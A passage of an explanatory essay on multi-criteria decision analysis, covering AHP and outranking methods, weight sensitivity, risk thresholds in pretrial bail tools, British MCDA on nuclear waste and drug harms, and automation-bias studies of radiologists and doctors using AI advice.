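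Defenders of AHP reply that value can depend on what else is available, since a rare feature may be worth less once it becomes common. That is plausible for someone buying a painting, but it is hard to see how it applies to a council that needs one site and gains nothing from a second one just like Y. REMBRANDT, the best-known alternative to AHP, combines comparisons using geometric means, which multiply the ratios. In this example, this would put Y ahead of X by 4 to 3 with or without Z.

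The reversal caused by option D came from a mistake that an attentive analyst would correct. But an analyst can follow every instruction in AHP and still get a reversal, which seems a good reason to avoid the standard version when options may be added or removed.

### Outranking methods

*Outranking* methods, which Bernard Roy and colleagues began to develop in France in the 1960s, limit how far a very good score on one criterion can make up for a very bad one on another. One option outranks another if there are enough arguments that the first is at least as good and no overwhelming reason to think otherwise.

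ELECTRE I, an early method of this kind, compares each pair of options using two numbers. *Concordance* is the total weight of the criteria on which the first option scores at least as well as the second. *Discordance* measures the strongest objection to favoring the first option. It is the second option's largest lead on any criterion, after each lead is divided by the largest gap between any two options on that criterion.

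| Comparison | Concordance | Discordance |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| A over C | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| B over A | 0.4 | 1.0 |
| B over C | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| C over A | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| C over B | 0.6 | 0.4 |

The analyst has to choose a minimum for concordance and a maximum for discordance. If concordance must exceed 0.55 and discordance must stay below 0.5, the only result is that C outranks B. A ranks neither above nor below the others, because its high cost counts as too strong an objection. If the analyst raises the discordance limit to 0.7, A outranks C and C outranks B, but A still doesn't outrank B. So the method can fail to produce a ranking. It aims for a shortlist and leaves the final choice to the decision-maker.

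ELECTRE I also ignores the size of a lead when calculating concordance, so a one-point lead counts as much as a sixty-point lead. Its results depend on the range of the options' scores, too. Adding option D doubles the largest cost gap, which cuts the discordance of A over C from 0.6 to 0.3, and A then outranks C even under the stricter limits.

PROMETHEE, a later outranking method, can give a complete ranking. For each criterion, the analyst chooses a function that converts one option's lead over another into a degree of preference between 0 and 1. An option's score is the average weighted preference for it over its rivals, minus the average weighted preference for its rivals over it. If any lead counts as full preference, A comes first with 0.2, followed by C with 0 and B with −0.2. If preference grows in proportion to the lead, C comes first, as in the weighted sum. Producing a complete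 ranking therefore requires an extra judgement, the choice of function, which can decide the winner and which most people would find hard to make. Adding a new option can still change the order of the others, because the scores depend on comparisons with rivals.

The Department for Communities and Local Government prefers weighted sums for most public decisions because they are more transparent and leave a clearer audit trail. It concedes that outranking methods reflect the fact that an option with one terrible score may be impossible to carry out, because the people it would hurt will lobby against it. A weighted sum can reflect some of this if the team first sets a minimum score, but the team then has to defend that minimum.

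### Testing the weights

*Sensitivity analysis* recalculates the results with different weights or scores to see whether the recommendation changes. The three-option example is quite sensitive.

| Weight on safety | Weight on cost | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 50 | 70 | 65 |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 60 | 64 | 66 |
| 0.7 | 0.3 | 70 | 58 | 67 |

Raising the weight on safety from 0.6 to 0.7, and lowering the other weight from 0.4 to 0.3, moves A from last to first. C wins only when the weight on safety is between about 0.57 and 0.67, a narrow range given how roughly people set weights. But C never comes last, whatever the weights, and it stays within five points of the winner throughout the table, so a committee that can't agree on how much safety is worth might reasonably settle on C.

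Larger models are often much less sensitive to changes in weights and scores, according to the UK's Department for Communities and Local Government. Options that do well on one criterion tend to do well on related ones, so moving weight between those criteria changes little, and a change in one score tends to have little effect among so many others. The department's guide has a worked example in which one option scores 40 on the first criterion in one table and 80 in the next, apparently by mistake, and ranks second either way.

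Analysts can find a good option without exact weights by using *rank order centroid* weights, which depend only on the order of the criteria by importance. The Department for Communities and Local Government reports that this method finds the best option 75% to 85% of the time, with an average loss of only 2% of the total score when it doesn't. It would miss the best option in this example, because with two criteria the weights are always 0.75 and 0.25. A would then score highest, although it scores six points less than C on the original weights.

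A result can hold up under sensitivity analysis and still be wrong. The analysis varies the numbers in a model but usually not its structure, so it won't detect a missing criterion, or one that gained weight because it was split into several. The family choosing a toaster tested their weights and found that one toaster stayed well ahead. They had not included size among their criteria because the magazine they relied on gave no dimensions. When they saw the toaster in a shop, they realized how long it was and bought a different one.

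Double counting can make a model look more robust. In the transport appraisals that counted the same accidents twice, moving weight from the number of accidents to their cost would barely change the ranking. An analyst might find that stability reassuring, even though it results from the double counting.

Analysts tend to change one input at a time. The Department for Communities and Local Government advises against testing uncertain weights and uncertain scores together, because the options' possible totals are likely to overlap too much to be informative. But that much overlap may mean the analysis doesn't support a choice between the options, which the decision-maker would want to know.

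### A threshold is also a weight

Whoever sets a predictive tool's *recommendation threshold*, the predicted risk above which it recommends intervening, introduces a weight, even though the tool has no list of weighted criteria. Suppose two mistakes are possible. A needless intervention, in a case that would have turned out well anyway, causes a loss of F. A miss, where nobody intervenes and the bad outcome happens, causes a loss of M. Correct decisions cause no loss.

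If the risk of a bad outcome is *p*, the expected cost of doing nothing is *p* × M, and the expected cost of intervening is (1 − *p*) × F. Intervening is better when

*p* × M > (1 − *p*) × F

which rearranges to

*p* > F ÷ (F + M)

If a miss is four times as bad as a needless intervention, the threshold for intervening is 1 ÷ (1 + 4), or 0.2. Anyone who sets a threshold has therefore implicitly chosen how bad a miss is relative to a needless intervention.

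| Threshold | How much worse a miss is than a needless intervention |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | Equally bad |
| 0.20 | 4 times as bad |
| 0.10 | 9 times as bad |
| 0.05 | 19 times as bad |

When a threshold is low, small changes to it greatly affect how bad a miss is implied to be relative to a false alarm. Lowering the threshold from 0.10 to 0.05 more than doubles this ratio. When an institution sets a threshold by capacity, as the hospital did when it automatically considered the top 3% of patients for extra care, the implied ratio depends on how many places are available and may not match anyone's values.

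The formula leaves out any cost of intervening that applies whether or not the intervention was needed. Including such a cost raises the threshold. If M is 1, F is 0.25 and each intervention costs a further 0.1, the threshold rises from 0.20 to 0.28.

### How the Public Safety Assessment becomes advice

The *Public Safety Assessment* (PSA) is a scoring tool that dozens of American jurisdictions give to judges who decide whether, and on what conditions, to release people awaiting trial. It estimates the risk of failure to appear in court, a new arrest and a new arrest for a violent offence. Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *PSA Research Summary* (2021) counts a missed hearing as a failure to appear only if the court responds with a warrant or something similar.

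The Public Safety Assessment uses nine factors, all about age, the current case or criminal history. It gives each factor points according to how strongly that factor is statistically related to the outcome (Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research, *Public Safety Assessment*, 2020). *Safe Policy Learning through Extrapolation* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2021) lists the points.

| Factor | Failure to appear | New arrest | New violent arrest |
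|---|---|---|---|
| Current violent offence, aged over 20 | | | 2 |
| Current violent offence, aged 20 or under | | | 3 |
| Pending charge at time of arrest | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Prior conviction, misdemeanour or felony | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Prior convictions for both | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| One or two prior violent convictions | | 1 | 1 |
| Three or more prior violent convictions | | 2 | 2 |
| Prior sentence to incarceration | | 2 | |
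| One failure to appear in past two years | 2 | 1 | |
| Two or more in past two years | 4 | 2 | |
| Failure to appear more than two years ago | 1 | | |
| Aged 22 or under | | 2 | |

Fixed cut-offs convert the first two totals into scores from 1 to 6. For example, a new-arrest total of 7 or 8 points becomes a score of 5, and 9 or more becomes a 6. The third total produces only a yes-or-no flag, which appears at 4 or more points. Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *PSA Requirements* (2022) forbids users to combine the three results into one score.

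Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research stresses that the assessment itself doesn't recommend release or detention. Local officials write a framework, now usually called a release conditions matrix, that turns the scores into advice. The organization's *Guide to the Release Conditions Matrix* says the matrix should fit local law and policy and take account of available resources.

The same scores can therefore lead to different advice. A hypothetical 30-year-old defendant faces a violent charge that is not among the most serious, and has one previous conviction, also for violence. He scores 2 for failure to appear and 2 for a new arrest. He also has 4 points for a new violent arrest, 2 from the current charge and 2 from the earlier conviction, which is just enough for the flag.

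In Dane County, Wisconsin, the framework that Ben-Michael and colleagues studied recommended cash bail automatically for anyone with the flag. Without it, he would have qualified for release on a signature bond, because both his scores were below 5. In the matrix of the City of New Orleans, the flag raises a defendant by one risk level. This defendant would go from the lowest of five levels to the second lowest. (Dane County has since changed its framework.)

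The points come from statistics, but the cut-offs and the matrix involve judgements about how bad each kind of error is, which officials can make without stating them. In Dane County a score of 5 on either scale was enough for a recommendation of cash bail, so the framework treated a high risk of missing court like a high risk of a new arrest. Those are different harms, and a 5 on one scale need not mean the same probability as a 5 on the other. If about 30% of people with a given score would be re-arrested after release, recommending bail from that score upwards implies that releasing someone who is then re-arrested is a little over twice as bad as requiring bail from someone who would not have been.

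Ben-Michael and colleagues used 1,891 cases from Dane County to look for a better rule for the violence flag. They accepted a change only if it would not make outcomes worse, even under the least favourable assumptions consistent with the data. When they gave a new violent offence a low enough weight, they could safely flag fewer people, but with a high weight their method kept the existing rule. That is weak support for the existing rule, because the method keeps it whenever the data can't guarantee an improvement. They also looked for a better matrix, but the data were too noisy to justify any change.

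### What intervention would change

The threshold formula assumes that intervention works, because it counts no harm from a bad outcome once somebody has intervened. But people on cash bail are sometimes re-arrested too. Imai, Shin and colleagues (2026) argue in *Triage Score* that a risk score is the wrong basis for a recommendation because it predicts only what would happen without intervention, and a judge also needs to know what would happen with it.

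They divide defendants into four types according to what would happen under each decision:

- *Safe* defendants would not be re-arrested either way.
- *Preventable* cases would lead to re-arrest only after release without bail.
- *Backlash* cases would lead to re-arrest only if the judge imposed bail.
- *Hopeless* cases would lead to re-arrest either way.

A risk score puts preventable and hopeless cases together, because both end in re-arrest if the judge does nothing. Bail achieves something only in the preventable ones. If a re-arrest costs M whichever decision came before it, and bail itself costs *c*, then bail is worth imposing when

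(risk without bail − risk with bail) × M > *c*

Setting bail might lower one defendant's risk of re-arrest from 60% to 55% and another's from 30% to 5%. If imposing bail does a fifth as much harm as a re-arrest, it is justified only when it lowers the risk by more than 20 percentage points. Only the second defendant's risk falls that much, even though the first defendant's risk score would be twice as high.

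A *triage score* would estimate the probability that a person belongs to each of the four types. Decision-makers would then assign a value to each decision for each type, which could include regret over imposing bail on someone who was safe. Imai and colleagues acknowledge that when there are only two possible decisions, ordinary losses can represent anything regret would add. The stronger part of the argument is therefore about effectiveness, and it applies to any tool that ranks people by risk to decide who gets help or restrictions.

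Nobody can observe a person's type, because a court either imposes bail or doesn't, and the outcome of the other decision remains unknown. Imai and colleagues instead estimate average results for groups, which requires two assumptions. One is that the value of a decision is a sum of separate parts for what happened and what would have happened. The other is that judges' decisions depend only on information that the researchers also have. The second assumption is fairly plausible for the Utah courts they studied, where judges made the first decision from files without a hearing and the researchers obtained the same files. It would be much harder to defend in a court where the judge sees and hears the defendant.

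The researchers applied the framework to a randomized trial of the PSA in Utah, covering nearly 10,000 cases, and varied the weights given to different harms. Those weights affected both the best policy and whether judges did better with the PSA than without it. Treating bail as more harmful favoured the PSA because judges who saw it were more lenient on average. Under some weights, when the researchers counted a missed hearing as a harm even if the defendant was on bail, the best policy recommended substantially less bail than one based only on risk.

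Imai and colleagues have not built a triage score for any court. Building one would require good evidence of how bail affects different kinds of defendant. Officials would also have to state how much weight they give to different harms, which they can leave unstated when they use a risk score. Without good evidence, a triage score could be less reliable than the risk score it replaced. But a court that relies on a risk score also makes an assumption about what bail achieves, though that assumption is less visible.

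## Multi-criteria analysis in British policy on nuclear waste and drugs

The decision analyst Larry Phillips guided the weighting in two of Britain's best-known public uses of multi-criteria decision analysis (MCDA). One compared ways of managing radioactive waste, and the government accepted the main resulting recommendation in 2006. The other, which Phillips published in 2010 with the psychiatrist David Nutt and the chemist Leslie King, ranked drugs by the harm they do. It had no visible effect on drug law. Both used swing weights, so the technique does little to explain the difference in outcome.

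### Restarting a stalled policy

In 1997 the government rejected a proposed underground laboratory near Sellafield in Cumbria, which the nuclear industry's waste agency had planned as a step towards a repository. Opposition had defeated several earlier schemes. In 2003 ministers set up the Committee on Radioactive Waste Management (CoRWM) to start again, and asked it for recommendations that would both protect people and inspire public confidence. Dietz and Morton (2011), in *Strategic appraisal of environmental risks*, list academics, a lawyer, a lay member and a prominent environmentalist among its members. Some members had spent much of their careers in the nuclear industry, while others opposed government policy on it.

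CoRWM compared methods of managing waste and left the choice of site for later. Its final report, *Managing our radioactive waste safely* (2006), describes a long list of 15 options, including sending waste into space and burying it in ice sheets. The committee dropped four that were really treatments for waste and split storage into temporary and permanent versions, which left twelve. It then put these through ten pass-or-fail tests, such as whether an option would break an international treaty. The tenth test, which came from public consultation, ruled out sending waste abroad if Britain could deal with it at home.

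Eight options failed, which left temporary storage, two kinds of geological disposal (burial in vaults and tunnels deep underground), and shallow burial for waste from dismantled reactors. One of the two kinds, phased disposal, would delay sealing the repository after the waste went in, possibly for centuries. The committee divided these four options into 14 variants for the MCDA.

Specialists scored the variants on 27 criteria, grouped under 11 headings. The committee wanted both the industry and environmental groups at the scoring workshops, but fewer environmental groups took part than it had hoped, especially in the safety workshop. It admitted that this may have increased agreement on the scores. It then published the scores for comment and used the replies in its sensitivity tests.

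The committee never weighted two of the headings, cost and public safety after the first 300 years. Cost estimates were too uncertain. The committee also assumed that storage would last 300 years at most, so the MCDA compared all the options over that period. The comparison therefore left out the main objection to burying waste, that a repository might leak thousands of years from now, and members had to assess that risk separately.

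### Whose weights?

Citizens' panels, schools, people living near nuclear sites and several thousand users of a discussion guide told the committee which criteria mattered to them. Committee members then drew on these views to set the swing weights themselves, in public.

| Heading | Weight (%) |
|---|---|
| Public safety in the first 300 years | 23.3 |
| Security (against theft and attack) | 23.3 |
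| Burden on future generations | 16.0 |
| Flexibility (room to change course later) | 16.0 |
| Worker safety (radiation and accidents) | 7.7 |
| Environment | 7.1 |
| Implementability (proven methods, legal compliance) | 4.0 |
| Amenity (noise, traffic, views) | 1.7 |
| Social and economic effects | 0.9 |

The public did not set these weights, and CoRWM is generous in calling them largely consistent with many of the views it received. Groups using the discussion guide ranked the environment first, but the committee ranked it sixth. The schools put flexibility near the bottom, but the committee gave it the joint third-highest weight. Part of the gap arose because the public mostly rated importance, while the committee also considered how much the options differed on each criterion. Amenity, for example, got a low weight because its effects depend on a site that nobody had chosen.

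The headings also overlapped. "Burden on future generations" covered costs that later generations would pay, but also radiation doses to future workers and damage to the future environment, which resemble two other headings. Someone who cares about fairness between generations could defend counting these future effects separately. Halving the weight on this heading did not change the ranking of disposal and storage.

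### Testing the result

For high-level waste, the most radioactive kind, every form of geological disposal scored higher than every form of storage. The specialists thought that disposal would leave less work for future generations and that stores would become dangerous if society stopped looking after them. Phased disposal came first by a small margin. Its lead depended on a high score for flexibility, which was based on the assumption that people could retrieve the waste. Most committee members doubted that anyone ever would.

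The committee based its harshest test on the views of environmental groups. For this test, the committee gave much more weight to the environment, amenity and implementability, and lowered disposal's scores for future burden to match those of storage. Ordinary geological disposal still ranked first, but underground stores at existing sites were extremely close behind.

Flexibility had a weight of 15.6% in this test, slightly less than in the original model. In a separate test, storage overtook disposal only when the weight on flexibility reached about 35%. If the committee had combined the environmental groups' scores with even a moderately higher weight on flexibility, storage would probably have won. Disposal's lead was therefore less secure than it appeared in the separate tests. For uranium, which is less hazardous and might be useful as fuel, small changes in the weights put underground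 storage ahead.

At their next meeting, members judged each option as a whole, without the model. A large majority again preferred geological disposal for most kinds of waste. This only weakly confirms the model's result, because the same people had just set the weights and seen the results. The differences between their judgments and the model's results are more informative. Some members wanted to put plutonium in deep boreholes, where it would be hardest to steal, although the MCDA had ranked boreholes well behind the other forms of disposal. Members also seemed to care more about flexibility in discussion than its weight implied.

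The committee reached its final recommendations by negotiation. One member proposed a "rough strategy" that combined eventual disposal with secure storage in the meantime, and the committee amended it clause by clause. Members could not agree on how long a repository should stay open, so they recommended geological disposal without specifying the phased version that had scored highest. One member still thought the long-term safety of geological disposal had not been sufficiently demonstrated, but endorsed the package as a whole.

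### From recommendation to site

The committee made 15 recommendations in July 2006. They included disposal, more research, new stores that would last at least 100 years, and a search for sites limited to communities that volunteered and could later withdraw. Environmental groups supported much of the package but mostly opposed disposal as the end point. The Royal Society's *CoRWM* (2006) welcomed the draft recommendations and asked for a fuller scientific rationale. *Nuclear risk management on stage* (2009) calls the recommendations "remarkably well-received", but its authors had worked on the MCDA.

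IEMA (2006) reported that October that Ross Finnie, Scotland's environment minister, had accepted both geological disposal and the need for safe storage until it was available. The UK Government's formal response moved the programme on to implementation. (Scotland's next government rejected deep disposal the following year.)

Twenty years later there is still no site. Cumbria County Council ended one search in 2013 by voting to withdraw. *What next for UK's nuclear waste disposal plans?* (Cooper, 2026) reported in November 2026 that parts of west Cumbria were the only areas left in the current search, after Lincolnshire County Council also pulled out. Officials are looking at land near Seascale and Haverigg and at an area beneath the seabed off the coast. The committee had rejected placing waste in the seabed from ships, but tunnels would reach this area from land. The facility could take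 its first waste in the 2050s and cost between £20 billion and £53 billion in 2017–18 prices. A test of public support must come first. *Cumbrian environmental groups quit GDF nuclear waste talks* (Cavanagh, 2026) reported that environmental groups left one of the local partnerships in July.

The committee had recommended a right to withdraw, so the withdrawals do not show that the MCDA was wrong. But its broad consultation settled only which method the government would pursue, and left open whether any community would agree to host a facility.

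### The contrast with the Stern Review

Three months after the committee reported, the economist Nicholas Stern presented his review of climate policy to the British government. His team of Treasury civil servants used cost-benefit analysis, which values gains and losses in money as far as possible, and ran simulations to estimate how likely different temperature rises and costs were. They consulted academics and officials in many countries but had little contact with the general public.

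Dietz and Morton ask why two government reviews of long-term environmental risk differed so much. They do not think the science explains the difference, because both problems involved irreversible effects over very long periods, and in both, scientists understood the basic processes better than they could predict how a particular system would behave.

In their view, political context explains more. A waste repository needs a host community, and decades of failure had left the public suspicious of the nuclear industry and the state, so the government needed a process that people could trust. Most of the British public already wanted action on climate change, and the people to persuade were foreign governments that doubted the economic case. Ministers more or less chose the methods when they wrote the terms of reference, which mentioned "criteria" for nuclear waste and "costs and benefits"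 for climate change. Each team then used the methods it knew. One review of methods for the waste committee dismissed economic models in a single line.

Dietz and Morton think each review would have been stronger with some of the other's methods. The waste committee scored safety and flexibility but described the remaining uncertainty in words, so readers could not tell how large it was or how much research would reduce it. In its reply, the government was correspondingly vague about research and promised no new money. A decision tree, which lays out possible findings and the best response to each, could have shown when it would make sense to seal a repository. Stern could have asked the public how much it thought the present generation owed to later ones. Critics attacked him for choosing a low discount rate, which gives future benefits more weight, without properly showing how far his conclusions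 depended on it.

Dietz had worked on the Stern Review and Morton on the committee's MCDA, which may be why they call both "fit for purpose". Their involvement also makes their criticisms more convincing. Their political explanation is plausible, although two cases can't rule out other explanations. It is less clear that probabilities would have helped the waste committee win public confidence, because the estimates would have come largely from a scientific community whose links with the nuclear industry worried some people.

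### Ministers reject the advice on drugs

The Misuse of Drugs Act 1971 puts controlled drugs into three classes, with the heaviest penalties for Class A. Ministers must consult the Advisory Council on the Misuse of Drugs before changing a drug's class, but they can reject its advice. In 2007 they asked the council to review cannabis, which had been in Class C since 2004. The council recommended leaving it there. Jacqui Smith, the Home Secretary, moved it up to Class B in January 2009, and the next month she rejected the council's advice to move ecstasy down from A to B.

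Nutt, who chaired the council, criticised the cannabis decision in a lecture that the Centre for Crime and Justice Studies published in October 2009. He argued that alcohol and tobacco were more harmful than cannabis, ecstasy and LSD. Smith's successor, Alan Johnson, dismissed Nutt within days. Johnson wrote in *The Guardian* that Nutt could not advise the government and campaign against its policy at the same time. Nutt's supporters thought he had only presented evidence in an academic lecture. King and several other members of the council resigned, and Nutt set up the Independent Scientific Committee on Drugs, now called Drug Science.

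### Ranking drugs by harm

The MCDA came a year after Nutt's dismissal and so was not the reason for it. *Drug harms in the UK* (Nutt, King and Phillips, 2010) ranked 20 drugs on 16 criteria, nine for harm to users and seven for harm to others. The advisory council had drawn up the criteria in 2009. Members of Nutt's new committee and two invited specialists scored the drugs in a one-day workshop.

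On each criterion, the most harmful drug scored 100 and 0 meant no harm, so a score of 50 was supposed to represent half as much harm as a score of 100. The group then set swing weights and settled their differences by discussion. Harm to users received 46% of the total weight and harm to others 54%.

| Drug | Overall score | Legal status in 2010 |
|---|---|---|
| Alcohol | 72 | Legal |
| Heroin | 55 | Class A |
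| Crack cocaine | 54 | Class A |
| Tobacco | 26 | Legal |
| Cannabis | 20 | Class B |
| Ecstasy | 9 | Class A |
| LSD | 7 | Class A |

Alcohol came first because of its harm to other people, which contributed 46 of its 72 points. Crack cocaine got 37 of its 54 points from harm to users, so giving that harm more weight would raise crack's score relative to alcohol's. A simple calculation from these figures suggests that harm to users would need about 70% of the weight before crack overtook alcohol, so the order of the two drugs is fairly robust to changes in this weighting.

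It depends more on the choice of criteria. Nutt and King published an earlier ranking with two colleagues in 2007. Its nine criteria counted equally, only three of them concerned harm to society, and alcohol came fifth. The 2010 list had one criterion for crime and another for economic cost, which included the cost of crime. This looks like double counting, as in the transport appraisals.

### What a harm ranking can settle

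In the journal *Addiction* in 2011, Jonathan Caulkins, Peter Reuter and Carolyn Coulson objected that no single ranking of harm could settle how the law should classify drugs. The harm a drug does depends on how people use it and on the law itself. Some of heroin's harm comes from the illegal market, where users don't know how strong a dose is. Alcohol does so much damage to others partly because it is legal and so many people drink. A minister therefore needs to know how harm would change if the law changed. Imai and colleagues raised a similar problem with bail, noting that a defendant's risk score does not show what bail would achieve.

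The reply, *Let not the best be the enemy of the good*, defended the ranking as an improvement on the judgements it would replace. If the criteria and scores are explicit, others can challenge and correct them. Nutt, King and Phillips had acknowledged in the original paper that a drug's legal status affects its harms, and that they had not counted benefits.

The reply is a good answer to the complaint that the ranking was imperfect, but it does not answer the point about changing the law. Even a perfect measure of current harm would not predict what would happen after a drug moved to another class. The ranking can still be used to question whether the current classes reflect harm. *MCDA Comparison of Drug and Alcohol Harms in the UK* (2010) states that one aim was to compare harms with current controls. If a government claims that its classes reflect harm, it needs to explain why a drug that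 scored 9 is in Class A.

### Why the receptions differed

| | Radioactive waste | Drug harms |
|---|---|---|
| Who commissioned the analysis | Ministers | Nobody in government; Nutt's new committee ran it |
| Who set the weights | Members of a mixed committee, after wide consultation | Drug specialists, in a one-day workshop |
| Whether ministers had accepted the question | Yes, they had no long-term policy and wanted one | No, they had recently confirmed the existing classes |

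The last row probably matters most. Ministers had asked how to manage nuclear waste and had no existing position to defend. But nobody in government had asked for an overall ranking of drugs, and one that rated alcohol more harmful than heroin implied criticism of decisions ministers had just made.

Commissioning advice did not ensure that ministers would follow it. They rejected the advisory council's advice on cannabis even though they had asked for it, after the prime minister, Gordon Brown, had signalled that he wanted a stricter classification. Public consultation may have helped the waste committee, since it gave ministers some evidence that people would accept disposal. Consultation on the drug weights might have made the ranking harder to dismiss as the opinion of a few specialists, but it would not have made ministers want to reopen the question.

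The two recommendations also had different consequences for ministers. Accepting geological disposal committed them to a project that would take decades, with the hardest local decisions still to come. Moving ecstasy to a lower class would have brought immediate political criticism. Two cases are too few to separate the effect of this difference from the effects of consultation and commissioning.

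### Where British guidance allows MCDA

UK government guidance from May 2024 gives multi-criteria decision analysis (MCDA) a narrow role in appraising public spending. Officials first rate the possible components of a policy red, amber or green against its critical success factors, and discard anything red. If one combination of components is all green, they take it forward without an MCDA. If no combination stands out and the trade-offs are complex, they can use MCDA to rank the components before assembling a shortlist of complete options.

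Once officials have a shortlist, they must switch to cost-benefit or cost-effectiveness analysis. This makes sense because the option with the highest MCDA total may still cost more than it is worth. The guidance also rejects "simple scoring and weighting", which lacks the swing weights needed to examine trade-offs. It requires officials to get help from a trained facilitator.

The waste committee worked in the opposite order, using pass-or-fail tests for the long list and MCDA for the shortlist. But the 2024 guidance is for business cases, so it does not cover how to run a national policy review or how ministers classify drugs. In 2011, Dietz and Morton found little systematic guidance for such reviews. They recommended that review teams consider a range of methods before choosing one, which neither the waste committee nor Stern had done.

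## Accepting wrong advice: automation bias

Most people who use advisory systems have minutes or seconds for each case, whereas ministers had months to consider the advice on nuclear waste and drugs. Having so little time makes automation bias more likely. Users may follow a wrong recommendation despite contrary evidence, or miss something because the tool didn't flag it.

### Errors of commission and omission

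Much of the early research concerned aviation. In an experiment that Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published in 1999, students watched the gauges of a simulated aircraft while doing other flying tasks. Some also had an automated aid that monitored the gauges. It was usually right but failed at a few points. The gauges were always accurate, so anyone who checked them could have caught the aid's failures.

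The participants with the aid made two kinds of mistake. An *error of commission* is following a wrong prompt, such as an instruction to act when the gauges show no action is needed. An *error of omission* is missing something the tool did not flag. When the aid did not flag a problem, participants with the aid were more likely to miss the problem than participants who had only the gauges.

Omission errors are harder to find in an institution's records. If a caseworker follows a wrong recommendation, an auditor can later compare it with the facts of the case. But if the tool fails to flag a case, there is no recommendation to check, and the caseworker may never open the file.

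### Why people might defer

In *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2022) report two explanations from older research for why people accept wrong advice from automated systems. One is that checking the advice takes effort, and people tend to avoid demanding mental work. The other is that people believe automated systems are inherently superior to them.

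Workload adds to the problem. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) summarises a 2010 review in which Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey attributed automation bias to how people divide limited attention. Someone with several tasks will probably give less attention to one that a tool seems to be handling. On this account, even a conscientious person can miss an error because they are busy with other tasks.

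People also learn to trust a tool that is usually right. *First, do NOHARM* (2025), a study of AI advice to doctors, points out that high accuracy can therefore make the remaining errors more likely to pass unnoticed. Suppose checking a recommendation takes five minutes and always reveals any error. A user would spend about 17 minutes checking for each error found if the tool is wrong in 30% of cases, and 250 minutes if it is wrong in 2%. Checking the more accurate tool may still be worthwhile if the error is a missed cancer, but 49 of every 50 checks will find nothing, which could lead users to stop checking.

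Some kinds of advice take more effort to check than others. Liu, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, report that people defer more when advice is harder to verify. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, contrasts two medical examples. When software flags a spot during a colonoscopy, the doctor can check it by looking at the spot. When a language model proposes a diagnosis, checking it takes much the same reasoning as making one from scratch. Sánchez hypothesizes that this difference explains why some tools help doctors more than others, but nobody seems to have tested this directly.

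People may also accept wrong advice because they feel less responsible for a decision when a tool seems to be in charge. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc cite earlier work that calls this a "moral buffer". This explanation is plausible, especially in offices where several people handle a case, but the experiments below don't separate the effect of feeling less responsible from the effects of trusting the tool or saving effort.

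### Radiologists and a simulated tool

Some of the largest measured effects come from breast screening. *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists each read 50 mammograms and gave each one a category on BI-RADS, a standard scale for breast findings that helps doctors decide what to do next. Beside each image was a category that an AI system had supposedly suggested.

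The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Of the next 40 suggestions, 12 were wrong. The group sizes in the table come from *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), a press release by RSNA, the radiological society that published the study.

| Experience | Radiologists | Correct category after a right suggestion | Correct category after a wrong suggestion |
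|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups did almost equally well when the suggestion was right, and experience made a difference only when it was wrong. Even the most experienced radiologists, who averaged more than 15 years' experience, misread more than half the images that came with a wrong suggestion. Inexperienced readers were also the most likely to follow a suggestion that was too high, an error that could send a healthy woman for further tests.

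The AI system did not exist, and the researchers chose the suggestions themselves. The experiment therefore measures how radiologists respond to advice they believe comes from AI. The mistakes of a real product might be easier or harder to spot. The readings also had no consequences for patients, and Sánchez notes that an error rate of 12 in 40 is far higher than that of systems in clinical use.

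Average accuracy depends heavily on how often the tool is wrong. If the radiologists responded to each suggestion as they did in the experiment, the inexperienced group would get 62% of categories correct and the very experienced group 71% with a tool that was wrong 30% of the time. With a tool that was wrong 5% of the time, they would get 77% and 80%. At that lower error rate, a hospital that tracked only average accuracy would see little sign of a problem, even though its inexperienced radiologists would still get four in five of the wrongly advised cases wrong.

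The study had no unaided reading either, a limitation the researchers acknowledged, as Diagnostic Imaging reported. The gap of 60 percentage points for inexperienced readers is therefore between their accuracy with right advice and their accuracy with wrong advice. If they would have categorised 65% of the images correctly on their own (an invented figure), wrong advice lowered their accuracy by 45 points and right advice raised it by 15. Without a first judgement from each reader, we also can't separate over-reliance from mistakes the reader would have made alone.

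Sánchez describes a smaller study of omission errors that did include unaided reading. Ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts while researchers tracked their eyes. For cancers that the AI missed, the readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they found) was 71% without the AI and 39% with it. With the AI, they also looked at these cancers less often and for less time, according to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*. This is good evidence that a missing prompt can change where people look, but the researchers included unusually many AI errors in the test set, and ten readers are too few for a precise estimate.

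### Wrong diagnoses from language models

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial of 44 doctors in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All had completed a 20-hour course on using AI, including how to evaluate its output. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half the doctors had access to the original recommendations. The other half had access to a version in which the researchers had planted errors in the recommendations for three of the six cases.

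The errors were subtle but clinically significant, and the researchers expected trained doctors to be able to spot them, according to the trial registration copied by MedPath. NEJM Clinician reported that about 70% of the doctors in both groups chose to consult the model.

Reviewers who did not know which group each doctor was in scored the doctors' reasoning. Doctors with the original recommendations averaged 84.9%, and those with the altered ones averaged 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The doctors' first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases in the first group and 76.1% in the second. These averages appear to cover all six cases, including the three in which both groups saw sound advice. If so, the gap on the altered cases was probably about twice as large.

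The trial shows that 20 hours of training did not prevent the harm. It does not show that the training was useless, because there was no untrained group. As in the mammography experiment, nobody worked without advice, so the trial also does not show how much worse the doctors did than they would have done alone.

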